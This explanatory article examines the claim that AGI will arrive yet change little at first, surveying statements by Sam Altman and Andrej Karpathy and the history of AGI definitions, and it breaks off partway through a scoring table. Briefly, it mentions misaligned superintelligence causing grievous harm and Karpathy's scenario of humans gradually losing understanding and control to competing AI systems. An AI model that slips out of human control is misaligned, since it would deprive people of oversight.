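# What it means to say that AGI will arrive and change little at first, and how definitions of AGI have shifted

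## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad ability at about the human level or above. Since early 2024, some of those who build AI have said that AGI will come, perhaps quite soon, and that most people's lives will go on much as before for some time afterwards. The best-known advocate of this view is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who joined its rival Anthropic in 2026, has defended a similar view. Many people have instead expected AGI to arrive suddenly and upend society. Altman and Karpathy's claim is about timing, and neither holds that AI will never change much. How strong the claim is depends on how one defines "AGI" and "change".

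### Capability, use and effect

OpenAI's charter, as VentureBeat reported in January 2024, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Other people apply the term to much less capable systems. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

A system's capabilities, its use, and the effects of that use can arrive at different times. Suppose a system can draft any contract as well as an experienced lawyer. The capability exists once developers finish the system, but use begins when law firms adopt it for client work. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and habits diffusion. Effects such as lower fees and fewer junior lawyers come later still, if they come. Someone who says that AGI "changes little at first" might mean a delay before people use it, or a delay between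 its use and its effects.

People who disagree about AI's future often disagree only about what it will be able to do. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of their own company, Anthropic. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups disagree widely about what AI will be able to do, but roughly agree about what would follow. Altman's position is unusual because he expects the capability to arrive early but doubts that so much will follow straight away.

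### Altman's versions, 2024 to 2026

Altman's earlier public statements had been graver. In a February 2023 post for OpenAI, he wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, one whose aims diverge from what people want, "could cause grievous harm to the world". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he said that when AGI came the world would "freak out for two weeks" and people would then go back to human things. He called it a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a much better model every year. In another conversation that week, he said that it "will change the world much less than we all think", and he said the same about jobs. VentureBeat noted that Davos is an economic gathering and that OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman only two months before. That may explain the softer tone, but it has no bearing on whether he was right. But on a panel that week,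 described in Hetzner (2024), *ChatGPT's creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, Altman conceded that "it does feel different this time" and said he expected stress to rise with each step towards very powerful AI.

In a talk at Stanford the same year, the speaker said that AGI, like other major technologies, would change things less than people think in the short term and more in the long term (STVP, *The subtle dangers of AGI*, 2024). He worried about whether society could work out a new social contract in time.

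Sam Altman gave the fullest version of the claim at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024. Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* reports his guess that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He played down the disruption to ordinary life but still expected faster growth, saying the world would go on "mostly the same way" although "the economy moves faster, things grow faster". After that would come "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

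Short retellings tend to omit the second half of the same answer, in which Altman said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". In its 2023 post, OpenAI had linked these concerns directly to AGI, warning of serious misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, took him to mean that the worst dangers may come between AGI and superintelligence. On that reading, Altman was placing much of the danger later without denying it. This prediction is separate from the one about daily life, and either could be wrong while the other is right. For example, a system could be dangerous inside a laboratory without having changed anyone's working day.

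In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and the singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Altman described a gentler change, in which people would still love their families and swim in lakes, and "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different". He also wrote that the decade would be unlike any earlier time in other very important ways, and that whole classes of jobs would disappear.

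Altman reconciles the two halves of the essay by appealing to habituation. Wonders become routine, and progress looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back, but "it's one smooth curve". This differs from his claim at Davos that the world would change less than expected, because here the world may change enormously while people get used to it. A general feeling of normality is therefore weak evidence that little has happened. Altman adds a large proviso that if AI lets researchers do ten years' work in one year, or in a month, "the rate of progress will obviously be quite different". He thought the first signs were already visible, in what he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and said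 in June 2026 that nobody should regard this as inevitable and that "we are not there yet".

By December 2025, Sam Altman was suggesting that AGI might already have arrived. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that he proposed on the Big Technology Podcast agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He said it had not changed the world much, though it would in the long term. He regretted that nobody had properly defined AGI and proposed a definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify if it could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even one helped by AI.

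In a July 2026 interview, Altman said that humanity was already in the singularity, on an exponential curve with no single point of ignition, and that people in a world with superintelligence would be busier rather than idle, according to a Chinese report, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026). In an August interview, he admitted that he had been wrong to expect much more disruption very quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as saying that "the economy just has so much inertia". He said that people go on buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way, and he thought the slow pace might at least make the transition smoother. This is the first of these statements to attribute the delay directly to users and firms. The Davos remarks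 came less than a year after GPT-4, so he must have revised his expectation fairly quickly, at least in public.

In the autumn, Altman put more emphasis on safety. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported in September his view that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast the company moves. In an interview that the investment firm a16z released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". He uses the word loosely, since in July he had said humanity was already inside it. Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) reports that he was not very confident that people could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong, so he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it may go. He added that the limits need not last forever, because people will get smarter too.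 Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026) describes the proposal as common limits for the AI laboratories to agree on, while Sanders reports that he looked to governments for them.

Altman has not entirely given up the older claim. In the translated transcript in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he says that his altered sense of time has struck him more strongly than any concrete change in life so far. Daily life still looks ordinary in this account, but he is no longer confident about the next few years. He says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 rather well, and that in 2020 they could still roughly make out 2025, but that he can say nothing confident about 2029.

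### Karpathy's smooth curve

Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, reached a similar view in a different way. He explained it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He uses the definition of AGI he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. He complained that people now tend to leave out physical work, which by his rough guess limits the definition to 10% to 20% of the economy.

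He expects no break in the growth figures when AGI comes. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the statistics for gross domestic product (GDP) and could not find it. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its features and users accumulated so gradually that the effect averaged out into the same growth of about 2% a year. He expects AI to spread just as gradually and leave the growth curve unchanged. He does not think self-improvement alters this, since engineers have long used each generation of tools, from compilers to search engines, to build the next.

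Smooth growth can still bring large and unwelcome changes. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and Karpathy thinks that a world full of autonomous systems will be "extremely foreign" to live in. He thinks the most likely outcome is a gradual loss of understanding and then of control, as people delegate more to competing systems that fewer of them understand.

Altman and Karpathy therefore both expect AGI to change little at first, but they disagree about when it will arrive and how it will affect economic growth. At DealBook, Altman expected AGI soon and a faster economy with it. Karpathy thought AGI was ten years away and that the growth rate would probably stay the same.

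Patel pressed Karpathy on the growth rate. True AGI would be labour itself, he argued, billions of extra minds that start companies and find their own place in the economy as a capable immigrant does. Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10% a year for decades with plenty of people and room to catch up. Karpathy answered that this presupposes a sudden jump without historical precedent. But Patel's argument does not need a jump. Growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year across the Industrial Revolution, and no single invention in 1770 or 1870 caused the rise. Because a smooth process can still multiply the growth rate, Karpathy's case for gradualness, even if it is right, does not establish that growth will stay at 2%. Karpathy questioned the quality of the older records and said he was "pretty willing to be convinced" either way.

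Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was harsher. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he found the position indefensible, partly because Karpathy, when asked about true AGI, seemed to him to describe something weaker. The objection has some merit, since Karpathy did say that the system would manage some things and fail at others, and that he did not expect a "fully general human in a box".

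Karpathy's estimate for the technology has become outdated faster than his view of the economy. In October 2025 he said it would take about a decade to make AI agents, systems that carry out work on their own, function like an employee. Within months he wrote that coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses its model Claude to speed up the research behind new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Neither step is a retraction of the 2% figure, since a programmer's working day can change completely without much effect on national output.

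### Three readings, and what would count against them

Altman's remarks support at least three explanations for why AGI might arrive and change little at first. They can all be true, but they lead to different conclusions about a year with little apparent change.

One reading is that the threshold is low. If "AGI" means a broadly useful system that still fails at a good deal of ordinary work, reaching it means little, and the lack of upheaval is no evidence about stronger systems. The "whooshing by" remark fits this reading best, since it is hard to picture the system in OpenAI's charter, better than humans at most economically valuable work, going by almost unnoticed. Testing this reading requires fixing a demanding definition in advance. If independent testers then found that a system met the charter's standard, and employment, prices and growth still looked ordinary several years later,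 a low threshold could not be the reason. A modest system that transformed work soon after reaching the threshold would also count against this reading. If people settle the definition only afterwards, by asking whether the world has changed, no observation can test it.

Another explanation is that the system is capable but society adopts it slowly. This is Altman's "inertia" and Karpathy's gradual diffusion, and slow adoption would give institutions some time to prepare. The explanation would be wrong if whole industries rebuilt their work around AI within a year or two of the capability appearing. It would also be wrong if firms that adopted the technology thoroughly gained hardly more than firms that ignored it, because the shortfall would then lie in the system and not in its users. The survey by Sacher and colleagues provides weak evidence for slow adoption. Among US adults who use AI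 at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Such a gap would be expected if most users have yet to catch up with the technology, but the staff also do different work, much of it presumably better suited to AI, and they are judging their employer's product.

On the last reading, the large changes come with superintelligence, and AGI is only a step toward it. Altman came close to saying this in his DealBook answer. Mass disruption of work or politics by systems still well short of Altman's candidate definition of superintelligence would count against this reading, as would a system that met the definition and left life unchanged. The claim's usefulness depends mostly on the time between AGI and superintelligence, which Altman called long in 2024. If AGI leads to superintelligence within a year, "little at first" may be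 true but of no practical use to anyone.

Several people close to the field now expect the period of little change to be short. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence would come by 2030, and possibly in 2027, because AI systems would soon match the best human AI researchers. He calls this a wild claim that he did not believe a few months earlier; at the start of 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to expect "significant, rapid change". Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 477* that the early stages of the singularity have begun. Altman has used much the same words since 2025, but his essay used them to explain why people might feel little upheaval, while Clark offers them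 as a reason to expect it.

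## What did AGI first mean, and how did it come to be defined by work?

The first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence" was Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, 18 years before Altman's company was founded. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he asked how the military balance would change once countries could automate the making of weapons. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any part of industry or the military that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

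So the term had to do with work from the start. Gubrud also expected major change, with such machines and nanotechnology together ending wage labour as a basis of the world economy. He doubted that machines would stay at the human level for long, because even one that merely reproduced human intelligence would not tire and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. But these forecasts are separate from his definition, which covers only what the systems can do, so systems could in principle meet it without changing the economy.

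The term caught on only after other researchers had reinvented it. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recounts that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says he dropped that title because narrow AI, built for one kind of task, is real AI too. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors preferred it to "strong AI", which implied that everyone else's systems were weak and which the philosopher John Searle had already used for a claim about minds. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

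Goertzel's circle wanted a name for a research goal that had gone out of fashion. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a rallying term for a group of outsiders who had kept going through the lean years of the 1990s, when, Goertzel recalls, anyone who talked of building thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Their goal was broader than that of ordinary AI research.

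### Breadth and level

A system's breadth is separate from its skill. Musser describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Goertzel has defined the generality of an intelligence separately from its degree, and he points out that no real system will ever be totally general. Breadth is therefore a matter of degree, as skill is, and the term "artificial general intelligence" does not specify how much of either a system needs.

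Having many skills does not make a system general either. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) imagines engineers combining many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. People also have uneven abilities, but they can apply what they have learned elsewhere to an unfamiliar problem, which the Kludge AI might not be able to do.

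If AGI only has to be broad, it would not be surprising for it to arrive and change little, because a system that does everything badly would not replace anyone. The claim is interesting only if the definition also sets a level of performance. Some researchers set that level by scoring mental abilities one by one. The industry has more commonly asked whether the system can do the work that people are paid for.

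### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His lecture slides list jobs including financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

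A test this broad was appealing partly because earlier milestones had been disappointing. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that grandmaster chess would bring machines very close to surpassing us. When MIRI looked back in 2013, computers had been beating the best players for about 15 years, but this had enabled them to do little else. Google's driverless car similarly relied on detailed road maps that its engineers had made beforehand. Such shortcuts are much harder to find for several hundred occupations. The article proposes a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence, though it concedes that this is a little unfair because probably no human could pass them all.

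Nilsson adjusted the test to require only that the jobs could be automated, whether or not anyone had automated them. He reasoned that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. Under this test, AGI can arrive while employment stays as it was. If he had required actual automation, a change in employment would have been part of the test.

### The Charter, word by word

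OpenAI took up the idea of work in its 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves work out of the definition and describes AGI more loosely as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". The Charter's wording is more precise, but anyone testing a system against it would have to make several decisions that OpenAI left open.

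The most important of these concerns the word "most". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that it is unclear what the word means and which tasks qualify. One could count jobs, tasks or wages.

Take an economy of 100 workers, each with a different job made up of ten equally long tasks. Forty of them work at desks and earn $66,000 a year, and the rest earn $36,000. Suppose that one AI system can do six of the ten tasks in every job. It passes if testers count tasks, because it can do 600 of the 1,000, but it fails if they count jobs, because it can't do any job from start to finish. A second system can do all forty desk jobs completely and nothing else. It fails on both counts, with 40% of the tasks and 40% of the jobs, but it passes if testers count wages, because those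 jobs pay 55% of the total.

| What the system can do | Share of tasks | Share of whole jobs | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of ten tasks in every job | 60% (passes) | 0% (fails) | 60% if each salary is split across its tasks, 0% if it is not |
| Every task in the desk jobs, nothing else | 40% (fails) | 40% (fails) | 55% (passes) |

These two systems would probably affect working life very differently. If the system does six in ten of the tasks in every job, the remaining tasks add up to forty full-time jobs, but an employer can cut staff to that number only by moving tasks from one person to another. A surgeon's remaining tasks cannot go to an electrician. If few tasks can move, all 100 people keep their jobs, and AGI, as defined by the share of tasks it can do, has arrived with hardly any effect on employment. So small an effect would be much stranger if AGI meant a system able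 to do most jobs from start to finish.

Other writers specify how to count the work. Karnofsky's (2016) *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold at AI that can do the tasks that make up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, over half of total world wages, or both. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe a test that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours. An AI agent passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Mann sets the threshold at passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

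"Highly autonomous" is vague in a similar way. A system that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check clause by clause may outperform the lawyer at drafting, but the lawyer still does part of the job. Karnofsky requires the AI to work "unaided" and at about the cost of employing people. OpenAI's definition has no condition about cost, so it would include a system that outperformed human workers but cost ten times their wages, which few firms would have reason to use. "Humans" could mean the best person at a task, an average one or someone picked at random, as Fletcher and Khan point out. The plural "systems" also matters, because a large collection of specialist programs might meet the definition together although none of them was general in Goertzel and Legg's sense.

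OpenAI's Charter did not exempt physical work from its definition of AGI, and Karpathy objects to leaving it out. He guesses that digital work is a small share of the economy. If he is right, a system confined to computers could outperform people at everything it attempted and still fall far short of outperforming them at most economically valuable work. Google avoids this problem by referring to "most cognitive tasks". Dropping physical work from the Charter's definition makes AGI easier to reach, but it also makes it more likely that cleaning, building and nursing will go on as before when AGI arrives.

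The phrase "economically valuable" raises a different problem, because automation changes what work is worth. Suppose a system takes over tasks that used to earn people $60 of every $100 in wages, and competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 97%. The same amount of work now sells for $1.80, while the tasks that people still do bring in $40 as before. The system's share of the value of all this work falls from 60% to about 4%, even though the system is just as capable. If testers use current prices, AGI may keep getting harder to reach as AI takes over more work.

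Karnofsky avoided this by counting the jobs and wages of 2016, when he was writing. But a fixed list of jobs becomes outdated. Most work in 1800 was farm work, and machines with a few operators now do most of that, but nobody considers those machines AGI. The word "unaided" in Karnofsky's definition would exclude them. A fixed list also makes it easier to imagine AGI arriving quietly, since AI could one day do most of the work of 2016 while people earned their living from things that nobody was paid for in 2016.

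### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His definition in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, is much more demanding than OpenAI's and covers several points that the Charter leaves open. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything that a person working remotely can do, using text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, and it does so more skillfully than the most capable humans. It works alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

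Amodei also specifies that the computers used to train the system can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A system that met OpenAI's definition might be so expensive to run that only a few copies existed, whereas powerful AI by definition can run as millions. If powerful AI arrived and little changed, that would therefore need much more explaining. But Amodei doesn't require it to account for any particular share of jobs or wages. Because powerful AI has no body, it might not satisfy Karpathy's reading of the Charter, even if it proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to.

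The definition does not include any effect on the world. Amodei treats those effects separately, looking at the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, because experiments and building hardware take time, and laws and habits are hard to change. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them. Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 as the starting point for *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on risks.

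### Definitions by effect

Some definitions are based on AI's effect on the world. Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy was deciding where to give money, so it wanted to focus on how much AI might affect people and set aside questions such as whether a machine has feelings. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of transformative AI for the organisation, says in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that the definition is meant to capture "the thing we care about" and stay neutral about everything else. A system could qualify without being general. Karnofsky's examples include AI that reads the scientific literature and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

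It is easy to underestimate how much change the definition requires. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, and published a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment to clarify it. On that chart, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than anything else in recorded history, including the Black Death and the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that even the mass surveillance AI already made possible, which might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, falls far short of this scale. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often put the threshold at a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An economy growing at 2% a year would then grow at 20%, doubling its output in about four years.

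If "AGI" means transformative AI, the claim that AGI will change little contradicts itself, because a system counts as transformative only if it brings about a major transition. We could reject the claim without looking at employment or growth, and a decade of little change would show only that AGI had not yet arrived. The same goes for any definition that requires a particular result in the world, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on.

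The words "at first" complicate the argument. Open Philanthropy explains in a footnote that it does not expect the whole impact to be visible within its forecast period. By then, developments in AI may have "locked in" the impact, much as the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. On this understanding, a system could be transformative and still change little for years, so the claim is consistent, but people living through those years could not tell whether the system qualified. If the threshold is instead a growth rate already measured by statisticians, the claim is contradictory again, because AGI and its large effect then arrive on the same date.

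Forecasters who define their subject by its effects tend to use its abilities instead when they need something definite to predict. Cotra told AXRP that she estimated the computing power needed for one model that could bring about the transition if people put copies of it to work everywhere. Such a model could exist for years before that happened. Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages also concerns what AI is capable of. He says that neither his rough definition nor his detailed one strictly implies the other, but that AI meeting the detailed one would "quite likely" bring about the transition too.

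That "quite likely" is a prediction about the world, and it is roughly what Altman and Karpathy doubt, at least for the early years. If AGI is defined by ability, as in Nilsson's, OpenAI's or Amodei's definition, evidence can help decide whether Altman and Karpathy are right. But this won't be as simple as comparing the world before and after AGI. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it expected AI to have a broad impact on society before AGI. If that is correct, AGI might seem to change little when it arrives because weaker systems had already changed a great deal.

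## How is AGI defined by mental abilities and by learning?

OpenAI's Charter and Nilsson's test define AGI by the work a system can do. Other researchers define it by a system's mental abilities, or by how well the system learns, and leave out jobs and wages. This matters for the idea of an uneventful AGI because a system could pass a test of mental abilities and still be of little use to an employer. A system that failed the test could also put people out of work.

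### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, worked with his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter on a definition that does not mention people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

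The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. Chess and guessing coin flips are both examples. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in one environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies each V by a weight and adds the results to get Υ, the agent's universal intelligence.

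An environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

Legg and Hutter had to weight the environments unequally, since there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

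Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex one and none in the others scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that collects 0.3 in each scores 0.3 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/1,024), or about 0.11, over a hundred times more. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the program can learn a little in almost any environment.

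Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure a program is the shortest for something, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and look for a practical substitute. AIXI, Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score, is not computable either.

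The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement is serious because the weights largely determine the ranking. Describing a hospital ward would take an enormous program, so an agent that ran a ward perfectly would gain almost nothing under the formula.

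Even if we could calculate Υ, we would not know which score counts as AGI. For that, Legg (2023) uses a plainer definition in *System Two Safety*, saying that an AGI must at least be able to do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". This definition compares AI with people again, so we still have to decide which people and which things to include.

### Two ladders

Google DeepMind's best-known definition of AGI divides progress into levels. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier definitions and proposes principles for a better one. Under these principles, a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it works inside. It should cover both performance and breadth, and it should not require a body. Like Nilsson's test, it should count a system's potential, even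 if nobody has put the system to work.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly's grammar checker | None |
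| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for instance, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system must meet a level's standard on "most" cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, and it may do much better on some.

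As in the Charter, the classification depends heavily on what "most" means. A system at the 95th percentile on 60% of cognitive tasks and at the 40th on the rest would be an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it means nine tasks in ten. Morris and colleagues expected the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. They left the exact figure to later research and did not propose a set of tasks.

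The ladder has five grades of performance above "No AI", but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and graded generality as well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their scale has five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. They also note, from research on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, that generality alone is not enough to transform a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to further inventions.

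Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI best matched most earlier ideas of AGI and that it "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". This is close to the opposite of Altman's prediction, though they say it in a table caption, without arguing for it. They put the Charter's definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso, and expected economic disruption and lost jobs at the Expert level in between. Competent AGI could therefore arrive before most of the job losses they expected, while AGI as the Charter defines it would arrive after them. They also rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write instructions good enough to use its full capability.

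OpenAI's own ladder, which it showed to its staff in July 2024, describes what a system does. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, lists the five levels:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents that can take actions.
4. AI that can help with invention.
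5. AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. The list has no percentiles or measure of breadth, and Goldman points out that AGI does not appear on it.

A system can also seem to reach one of OpenAI's higher levels without meeting the lower ones. AlphaFold has helped scientists make discoveries, which sounds like level 4, but it cannot hold a conversation, which is level 1. DeepMind's levels describe it more clearly, as superhuman but narrow. OpenAI's levels are easier to connect with daily life, though. A system that could run a whole company would obviously matter to the people who work there, but it is hard to picture how a system at the 90th percentile on most cognitive tasks would change a town.

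### Minimal and full AGI

Legg has since divided AGI into stages. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Superintelligence lies beyond that. In June 2026, Legg, Hutter and their colleagues published a report on this last step. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图：1亿人类水平的AI就是ASI* (2026), the report sets the threshold for superintelligence at what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years.

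Legg's proposed test has two parts. First, the system must pass a large suite of typical human tasks. Then teams of people with access to every detail of the system spend months looking for weak points, and the system passes if they find none. The test includes this search because any list of tasks is incomplete and developers can train a system for whatever is on the list.

Legg expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI after three to six years. If the largest changes come from scientific discoveries, minimal AGI might well change little, and those years would be the quiet period that Altman describes. But very little office work requires producing a new theory or a symphony, so a cheap and reliable minimal AGI could already do much of it. Slow adoption would still have to be part of the reason for any quiet period.

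The two stages are easy to confuse. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) gives DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which sounds like full AGI. It also reports Legg's forecast for AGI, which is about minimal AGI.

### Ten abilities and one score

At the end of 2025, Legg described AI systems as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, visual understanding and learning on the job, according to the summary of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). Two months earlier, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues had quantified that unevenness in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which set the bar for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

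The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on more than a century of test results. Psychologists gave many people many kinds of tests and looked for tests on which the same people tended to do well. If people who quickly spot the rule behind a series of shapes also tend to be good at logic puzzles, a common ability may explain both. The theory arranges these abilities in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow ones such as induction at the bottom.

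Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total score.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
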